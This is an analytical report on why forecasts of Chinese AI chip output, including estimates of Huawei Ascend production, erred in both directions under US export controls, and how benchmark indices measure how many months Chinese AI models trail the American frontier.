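# What Errors in Forecasting Chinese Chips Imply for Forecasts of China's Frontier AI

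## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train and run their models on specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of such chips and of the memory and machinery Chinese firms would need to make their own. The Chinese government has aimed to build a world-leading chip industry since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the restrictions have made indigenization, the replacement of foreign technology with domestic technology, more urgent.

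Outside observers have often underestimated China's chipmakers. According to *Where Are They Now*, from the newsletter Eye on China, China's dependence on American hardware is eroding faster than most people anticipated three years ago. Some observers conclude that because China's chipmakers beat expectations, its AI models will too. Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND comes close to this view when he writes that Western policymakers "shouldn't be surprised when China continues to catch up or make breakthroughs". The Washington think tank CSIS endorses the passage in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But DiPippo is writing about critical and emerging technologies in general, and his main reason is that he expects Chinese governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even while the wider economy is weak.

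Errors in chip forecasts could imply errors in AI forecasts for two reasons, which need different tests. The first is that better Chinese chips give Chinese developers more processing power, which gives them better models. The second is that the two kinds of error could have a common cause. If forecasters got chips wrong because they habitually underrate China's state support and deep pool of engineers, they could get models wrong for the same reason, whatever happens to the chips. DiPippo's argument relies mostly on this common cause.

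Both understandings require "Chinese progress" to be one thing, or several things that move together. Pessimists about China often assume this too. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party links weak chipmaking equipment to weaker chips, reliance on foreign cloud computing and lagging models in a single sentence. Each of those links may hold, but each is a separate claim, and a forecast about one can be wrong while a forecast about the next is right.

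### Milestones, quantities and capabilities

A forecast of a manufacturing milestone is a prediction of whether, and by when, a Chinese firm will do something for the first time. An example is "Will a Chinese company make a 7 nm chip by 2025?" One working product is enough for a yes, regardless of what it cost, how many units were made, or what share the factory had to throw away.

A forecast of quantity estimates how much compute there will be, meaning the processing power available for training and running AI models. Chips differ enormously in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's rated processing power by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and multiplying by the number of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with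 roughly a seventh of the power. Huawei's output in compute would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

"Chinese compute" can mean either what Chinese factories produce in a year or the stock that Chinese developers can use, which also includes chips they import, smuggle or rent abroad. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which argues for compute as the main measure of the US–China competition, estimates that at the end of 2025 the United States held 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's output with Huawei's gives a ratio of about 25 to one. The two ratios are compatible because the first counts the chips each country holds and the second compares a single year's production by two firms. But a forecaster who predicted "a large American lead in compute" would have trouble saying which ratio should be used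 to judge the prediction.

Shares can be even more misleading. Eye on China reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent by 2025, but such a share can rise without any growth in production. Suppose a country makes 100,000 chips and imports 900,000, making it 10 per cent self-sufficient. If an embargo cuts imports to 150,000, self-sufficiency rises to 40 per cent, although the country gets only a quarter as many new chips as before.

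Finally, a capability forecast is about how close the best Chinese model comes to the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at the time. Unlike a milestone, the frontier moves, so Chinese developers can improve quickly and still fall behind if American developers improve faster. Analysts usually express the distance in months, and the answer depends on which measure they choose.

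There is already some evidence that China's chipmaking and the quality of its AI models can diverge. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concludes that by mid-2025 the controls had badly held back China's production of advanced chips but had hardly held back the quality of its models. This is a problem for any forecast, optimistic or pessimistic, that infers the future of Chinese models from the record of Chinese chipmaking.

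### What an AI chip consists of

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished device that a customer plugs in. A finished AI chip has two main components. The logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, stores the data and supplies it fast enough to keep up with the logic die. Both sit side by side on an interposer, usually another slice of silicon, whose dense copper wiring connects them. Packaging means assembling these parts into one device. A single logic die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

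Different companies make these parts, using different machines. In China, SMIC is the leading maker of logic dies and CXMT is the leading maker of memory. The scarcest input limits the number of finished chips, so a breakthrough at SMIC adds nothing to output in a year when memory is the bottleneck, as Epoch AI thinks it is in 2026. Chinese-branded chips can also contain foreign parts. When analysts took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms.

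A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology for logic dies. Its name, such as "7 nm" (nanometres), once referred to a physical dimension on the chip but is now a label. A smaller number means the factory can pack transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, more densely. The density itself is a better guide than the name. According to Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Other things equal, doubling the density roughly doubles the computing hardware that fits in the same area.

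The main limit on density is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength prints finer lines in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial EUV machines, which cost more than $100 million each. SMIC was due to receive its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure, so SMIC has had to use DUV machines. These can still produce fine lines through multipatterning, which splits one layer of the circuit into several coarser patterns and prints them in turn. Each extra pass takes machine time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

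Manufacturing errors lower the yield, which is the share of dies that work. On the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die, so larger dies have lower yields. Huawei's 910C had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. At an invented rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones. A factory can therefore reach a milestone years before it can make the product cheaply or in bulk.

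### What models use compute for

Training creates a model. The developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which 10,000 of those chips could supply in under twelve days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $5.6 million. That figure caused much excitement in early 2025.

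The figure covers only the final training run, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a laboratory needs, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out. Developers also use compute for experiments, including the many that fail. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H800.

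Inference, or running a finished model, draws on the same pool and has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed matters more. Huawei sells a version of the Ascend 950 for each stage and reserves its scarce HBM for decode. An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic, so it doesn't capture this difference. It also excludes software quality, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to push real performance below the rating.

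The former US official David Feith argues that compute will probably decide the competition because it allows larger training runs, more experiments and wider deployment. A laboratory short of chips can choose which of these to cut. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in January 2025 probably because it lacked chips for inference. A forecaster who looked only at the quality of R1 would have missed that shortage. Counting only installed chips could also have led to a wrong forecast, since press reports at the time suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be idle.

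### The export controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. It extended the requirement in October 2023 to chips Nvidia had modified to fall just below the first limits, and in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, that spring and let sales resume in August. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), dated 15 January, officials review exports of the stronger H200 case by case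 instead of presuming refusal. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are to go into data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that same week that Nvidia had stopped shipping even the chips it had permission to sell.

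Any forecast of Chinese compute is therefore partly a forecast of American policy and of how companies will respond to it. According to CSIS, the officials who wrote the first rule expected it to leave Chinese customers with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip for China. Nvidia instead blew electrical fuses on its existing A100, which slowed its connections to other chips but left its processing power intact. The resulting chip, the A800, was legal to sell to China, as was the H800, a lightly re-engineered H100. Chinese firms bought both in huge numbers for a year. The officials badly underestimated the compute China would obtain because they misjudged Nvidia's response, so the episode is not evidence that China's chipmakers beat expectations.

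### The direction and size of an error

This report calls a forecast too low if China did more than the forecaster expected, or did it sooner, and too high if China did less or took longer. A later date or a larger gap means a weaker China, so a forecast of either is too low when its number is too big. For example, a forecast that a Chinese product would arrive in 2028 was too low by three years if the product arrived in 2025. A forecast that Chinese models would trail by twelve months was also too low if they trailed by six.

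The best unit for measuring a forecast error depends on what is being forecast. Years work for milestones and months for gaps between models. For compute, a ratio is better than a difference, because an error of 500,000 chips is huge when the true figure is 200,000 and trivial when it is 20 million. Probabilities are harder to score, because a milestone given a 20 per cent chance can happen without the forecast being wrong. A bias would show only over many such forecasts, if far more than a fifth of the milestones happened.

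In an invented example, a forecaster in year 0 considers a country without access to EUV machines. The forecaster reasons that the country's firms will have to develop their own before they can make a 7 nm AI chip, that this will take until year 6, and that mass production will follow quickly.

| Object | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 nm AI chip | Year 6 | Year 3 | Too low by three years |
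| AI chips made in year 8 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | Too high by a factor of 4 |
| Power of each chip, in H100-equivalents | 1.0 | 0.5 | Too high by a factor of 2 |
| Compute made in year 8, in H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | Too high by a factor of 8 |

Chinese engineers reached 7 nm early because they used multipatterning on the machines they had instead of waiting for EUV. Multipatterning also kept yields poor and production slow, and memory ran short as well. The early milestone and the low volume therefore partly share a cause. The forecaster's mistake was to assume that the first chip would be made by a method that led straight to mass production.

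A newspaper in year 3 would correctly report that the experts had underestimated the country. If an analyst then raised every forecast for the country, the forecast for compute in year 8, which was already eight times too high, would become even less accurate. The table doesn't show whether a forecast about the country's AI models would turn out too low or too high. That depends on how many foreign chips the country's developers could buy or rent in the meantime, and on what they managed to do with them.

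## Which forecasts about Chinese chips were wrong, and in which direction?

Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking have been wrong in both directions, depending largely on what the forecaster was trying to predict. Scoring them takes some care because some of the best-known forecasts were targets or policy aims, and the outcomes of the most recent ones are still estimates.

The Chinese government's own targets were much too high if treated as forecasts. Analysts usually read Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, as aiming for the country to make 40 per cent of the chips it uses by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The market-research firm IC Insights put the share for 2020 at about 16 per cent, and even that included the output of foreign-owned factories in China. Governments also set targets to spur people on, so a target isn't quite a forecast.

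Chinese lithography machines have also fallen short of forecasts. In 2020 Chinese media reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main lithography company, would deliver a machine that could make 28 nm chips by the end of 2021. Nearly four years after that deadline, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) said in written testimony to Congress that companies like Huawei still made all their AI chips on ASML's immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV equipment, and that China's HBM was made on them too. A Chinese prototype may exist, but if the testimony is right, it was not yet making AI chips.

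In the most famous surprise, by contrast, China did better than expected. American officials designed the controls of October 2022 to stop Chinese factories from making logic chips at roughly 14 nm or finer. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. There had been a warning a year earlier, before the controls existed, when the teardown firm TechInsights found a simple 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine.

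More recent forecasts concern the number of Ascend chips Huawei would make. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected at most 200,000 that year. In September *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, projected 805,000 for 2025 and a sharp fall in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed 400,000 for 2025. By then US officials believed Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* in Tom's Hardware. The outcomes for these forecasts come mainly from Epoch AI, and the 2026 outcomes are estimates because the year has a few weeks left.

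| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chinese government (target) | 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 | About 16% | Too high by a factor of 2.5 |
| 2020 | Chinese media | Domestic 28 nm lithography machine by end of 2021 | AI chips still made on ASML machines in November 2025 | Too high |
| October 2022 | US officials (policy aim) | No Chinese logic chips at 14 nm or finer | 7 nm phone chip on sale in August 2023 | Too low |
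| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | Too low by a factor of 4 |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | About right |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, without smuggling | About 1.5 million Ascends of all types | Too low by a factor of 5 or 6 |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 400,000 Ascends in 2025 | About 800,000 | Too low by a factor of 2 |
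| December 2025 | US officials, according to an unnamed source | "A few million" 910Cs in 2026 | About 430,000 910Cs | Too high by a factor of 5 or more |

Of the eight forecasts, four were too low, three were too high and one was about right. This tally means little by itself, especially because two of the low forecasts concern the same chips in the same year. The reasons for the errors are more useful, and Huawei's output in 2025 is the best case for studying them.

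### The forecast of 200,000 chips

The number first came from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) reported on 5 June that Lutnick had put China's capacity at about 200,000 advanced chips, the kind used in AI training or smartphones. That can't be right if it includes smartphone chips, because Huawei alone ships tens of millions of phones.

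A week later Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of export controls, testified before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* gives the fullest account. Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether Lutnick's number was the government's formal estimate, and whether it covered Huawei's AI chips or all Chinese ones. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend production capacity for 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. Press reports of "at most 200,000" were accurate. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler's warning against taking comfort from the number, since China was "catching up quickly".

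Three later estimates put Huawei's output at about 800,000 chips, four times the earlier figure of 200,000. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and projected 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs and mostly older, weaker 910Bs for the rest. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IDC's count is probably the best check on the other two, because Epoch AI takes some of its model inputs from SemiAnalysis. The SemiAnalysis projection also deserves less credit than a January forecast would, because two-thirds of the year had already passed.

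Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a lower estimate of about 300,000 910Cs for 2025, which people familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg that September. But the same people expected Huawei to have up to a million logic dies, including inventory. Each 910C takes two dies and each 910B takes one. If 300,000 910Cs used 600,000 dies, the other 400,000 could have gone into 910Bs, for a total of 700,000 Ascends, not far short of 800,000. The main disagreement is about the mix of 910Cs and 910Bs, because the SemiAnalysis projection requires nearly 1.5 million dies.

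Some errors came from confusion about what each number described. McGuire treated 800,000 as an aggressive scenario, "double the highest public estimates", although SemiAnalysis had published its figure of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, limited by a memory shortage, but this appears to be SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026.

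### Where the other 600,000 came from

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls, before its access was cut off. They estimate that China also acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million of those arrived in about a month, between the announcement of HBM controls in December 2024 and the date suppliers had to comply.

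The teardown that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C supports this account. TechInsights examined multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC responded that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since halted production, as Notebookcheck reported. The samples are not enough to establish what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts, but SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the 2025 Ascends needed nearly 1.5 million dies. The 2024 Ascends, about 507,000 chips and mostly single-die 910Bs, needed at most about 760,000 more. Even if a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, the stock of TSMC dies alone could have supplied both years.

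How many 910B and 910C dies SMIC has made is disputed. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though they expected many of the dies to sit unused for lack of memory. McGuire suspects that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in either chip, because Huawei planned to follow the 910C with a chip that had less processing power, which would be odd if SMIC could already make the 910C in bulk. The plan is suggestive, but Huawei might also have accepted a weaker chip in exchange for a better yield.

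Nearly all the Ascend chips of 2025 must have used foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI, the Chinese memory maker CXMT made too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascends.

Whether the official forecast was too high or too low depends on what the 200,000 was meant to count. If it meant finished Ascend chips, it was too low by a factor of four. If it meant chips for which SMIC could supply the dies, regardless of memory, it was too low by a factor of about seven on SemiAnalysis's figures, but may have been too high if McGuire's suspicion is right. If it meant chips with both logic and HBM made in China, it was far too high, because the true number was close to zero.

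Some officials did take the number to mean domestic production. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) took it as the number of Ascends that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". But Kessler's reported answer didn't limit the number to domestic production, and he went on to talk about where the chips would be delivered, which makes sense only for finished products. So the department seems to have been forecasting finished chips and to have gotten the number badly wrong.

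Stockpiles and leakage can explain most of that error, even if Chinese factories did no better than expected. The department seems to have missed the two stocks, which were large enough to account for the whole excess. Much of the relevant information was available in June 2025. TechInsights had analysed the TSMC die eight months earlier, and the surge in memory exports had ended in December.

If a forecaster underestimates how much a factory can produce, the error is likely to recur every year and may grow as the factory expands. A stockpile, however, raises output only until it runs out. Multiplying every later forecast of Chinese production by four to correct for the 2025 miss would wrongly assume that the boost from the stockpile will continue.

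American officials may have done something like this. In June they expected no more than 200,000 Ascends in 2025, and by December they reportedly believed that Huawei could make millions of 910Cs in 2026. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* describes this as a far faster expansion than they had previously estimated. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 430,000 910Cs, or 1.5 million Ascends of every kind. The source for the officials' December view is one unnamed person, who was discussing the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The view helped to justify that decision, which was made partly on the grounds that Huawei's systems had become competitive. Even so, the government probably went from a forecast four times too low to one several times too high within six months.

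### Why output rose in 2026 instead of falling

The SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 was more carefully reasoned than either of the official ones. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have ample capacity for logic dies by the end of 2025, leaving memory as the constraint. They thought Huawei's foreign HBM would run out at about the same time. They expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, and a 910C needs eight, so domestic memory would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless someone smuggled in more HBM.

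Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It breaks the total down by source of memory:

| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

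SemiAnalysis was modelling domestic HBM, and its forecast of that quantity held up well, though it was if anything somewhat too high. The forecast two million stacks of 16 gigabytes would have held 32 million gigabytes, while Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips, at 96 gigabytes each, implies about 23 million. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how much factory capacity CXMT gives to HBM.

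Part of the forecasting error arose because the stockpile lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of them, allowing for chips spoiled in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would make 350,000 910Cs at eight stacks each, or 280,000 after the same allowance for spoilage. Epoch AI then adds about 150,000 more, assuming that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025 and left more of it for 2026. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate because they rest on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative.

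About 60 per cent of the forecasting error came from a redesign. The 950PR appears to use memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power kind found in phones and laptops. CXMT already made this in large quantities, so Huawei could produce 750,000 chips without using any HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered this possibility but dismissed it because they thought such memory was too slow for leading language models or large-scale inference.

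Huawei got around that objection by building the 950PR for prefill and leaving decode to chips with HBM. Prefill involves so many calculations on each piece of data that slow memory does relatively little harm. The predicted memory limit was real, but it applied to the number of chips with HBM, and SemiAnalysis had assumed that every useful AI chip would need HBM.

The 950PR sacrificed considerable memory speed. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the 910C's and 40 per cent as much as the 950DT's. In a hypothetical case where a chip serving a single user must read 40 gigabytes of parameters for each token, memory speed alone would limit the 950PR to 40 tokens a second, compared with 80 for the 910C and 100 for the 950DT. A chip serving many users at once can use each read for all of them, but the 950PR remains a poor choice for decode.

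Each 950 also does less arithmetic than a 910C because its logic dies are smaller. Epoch AI equates the 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 with 880,000 H100s, or roughly half an H100 for each 950 and 0.8 for each 910C. By that rating, the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis projected for 2025 equal about 520,000 H100s, before counting any 910Bs. The number of chips therefore rose by nearly 90 per cent between the two years, but their rated processing power rose by no more than 70 per cent.

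The SemiAnalysis forecast was too low as a prediction of how many Ascends Huawei would make. Its exclusion of smuggling doesn't fully explain the error, because well over a million chips remain after subtracting those that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled memory. But the forecast was close to the number Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, so it was a better guide than the officials' "few million" to whether China can equip large training clusters from its own factories.

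The 1.5 million figure could still be wrong. It agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations, but other estimates are lower. In testimony in June 2026, Feith cited a range from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Epoch AI rates one B300 as equal to almost seven Ascend 950s, which makes the range about 420,000 to 1.1 million 950s. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. Its growth figure of 136 per cent implies only 900,000 for 2025, compared with the 1.65 million that IDC counted. DIGITIMES must be using a narrower definition of an AI chip, so its total can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

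Huawei's own announcements also mix good and bad news. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months and admitted that it could not meet demand. An observer could cite the earlier date as evidence that people underestimate Huawei, or the insufficient quantity as evidence that they overestimate it.

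### Why the surprises are easier to remember

Forecasts about Chinese chips were wrong in both directions, so they don't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate Chinese chipmaking. Forecasters were too pessimistic about whether SMIC could reach 7 nm with the machines it had, and too optimistic about how soon China could replace those machines or supply most of its own chips. Their forecasts of the number of AI chips included both kinds of error. The low ones left out stockpiled parts or didn't anticipate a redesign, while the high one was made after China had done better than expected. These eight forecasts are too few to show how often each kind of error occurs, and they are well-known forecasts rather than a random sample.

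The popular impression is more one-sided, probably because only some outcomes make news. When Huawei put a 7 nm chip in a phone, people could buy the phone and take it apart, and there was a specific date on which the experts were proved wrong. There is no such date when a lithography machine fails to appear. Accurate forecasts get even less attention. McGuire's count of Huawei's chips for 2025 was too low by half, but even the paper's most generous scenario had Huawei making only 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's current estimate is just under that. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples of it, which can mislead them when one kind of example gets most of the publicity.

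Selective memory can greatly distort how often experts seem to underestimate China. In a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts about Chinese chips, 60 are about right, 20 are too low and 20 are too high. If people remember 80 per cent of the low forecasts, because each ended in a visible breakthrough, but only 20 per cent of the high ones and 5 per cent of the accurate ones, they will remember 16 that were too low, four that were too high and three that were about right. From these, they would conclude that experts underestimate China about 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent and overestimates are just as common.

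## How far behind are Chinese AI models?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese AI models were probably three to seven months behind the best American ones. The range is wide mainly because Chinese models do much better on some tests than on others, but also because analysts convert test scores into months in different ways.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the low end of the range. It uses the Progress Index, on which the testing company Artificial Analysis scores models from different years. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best American score to 368.

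### How scores become months

The 93 days are a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. The gap depends on the day of measurement because it grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model shortens it. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro for public download. The same method gives 52 days for 23 October, when customers first got access through Moonshot's own service.

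A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. This is often the more useful number, but it has to be forecast. If the follower trails by d points, the backward-looking gap is roughly d divided by the leader's recent pace, and the forward-looking gap is d divided by the follower's future pace. The two gaps are equal only if the follower's future pace matches the leader's recent pace.

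Suppose the leader gained 12 points a year until a year ago, then gained 24 in the past year, going from 100 to 124. The follower has gained 12 points a year throughout and is now at 112. The leader passed 112 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. But at its usual pace, the follower needs another twelve months to reach 124. When a leader speeds up, the same gap in points corresponds to fewer months looking back, even though the follower still has as many points to gain.

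American developers have sped up in this way. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and the acceleration began in April 2024. Raschka's figures suggest another acceleration this autumn. The best American score was about 323 in June, about 337 at the start of September and 368 by December. At the summer's pace, Chinese developers would need about six months to get from 337 to 368, which is twice the backward-looking gap.

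Raschka and several other analysts compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The match isn't perfect, since Chinese companies keep some models closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

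### Broad measures of capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines AI models' results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A statistical method estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the capability score that best explains each model's results. The index can therefore compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

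On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The smallest gap was four months and the largest 14. These figures predate the 2026 releases.

The gap is harder to measure because two models rarely have the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. More than eight months before K2.6, GPT-5 had scored 150, just below it. The gap is therefore five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if counted from GPT-5. Analysts can also fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US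 Frontier?* because it depends less on single releases, but concedes that it can hide a real break in the trend.

The same gap can also look larger in points than in months. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months, or eight points, behind the frontier since January. But Epoch AI also estimated that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares the eight points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. The followers would therefore probably need more than four months to catch up.

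The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's evaluator, estimated a larger gap. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship model of April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier, based on a trend drawn from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and weighted the five fields equally.

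CAISI assigns each AI model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The odds that a model solves a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ−δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 12 times V4 Pro's (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5).

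How much this matters depends on the task. If V4 Pro solves a task 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9 to 1), GPT-5.5 solves it 99 per cent of the time (odds of about 112 to 1), and most users would hardly notice the difference. If V4 Pro solves a task only 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 58 per cent of the time. Overall benchmark scores show a smaller odds ratio, partly because each benchmark mixes tasks that are easy for both models with tasks that are hard for both. On the cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of tasks and V4 Pro solved 32 per cent, an odds ratio of about five.

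DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models only about two months old. CAISI's figure relies partly on non-public benchmarks, which outsiders can't check, and a US agency might have chosen tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so the results could not have influenced the choice, but the benchmarks could still happen to favour the strengths of American models.

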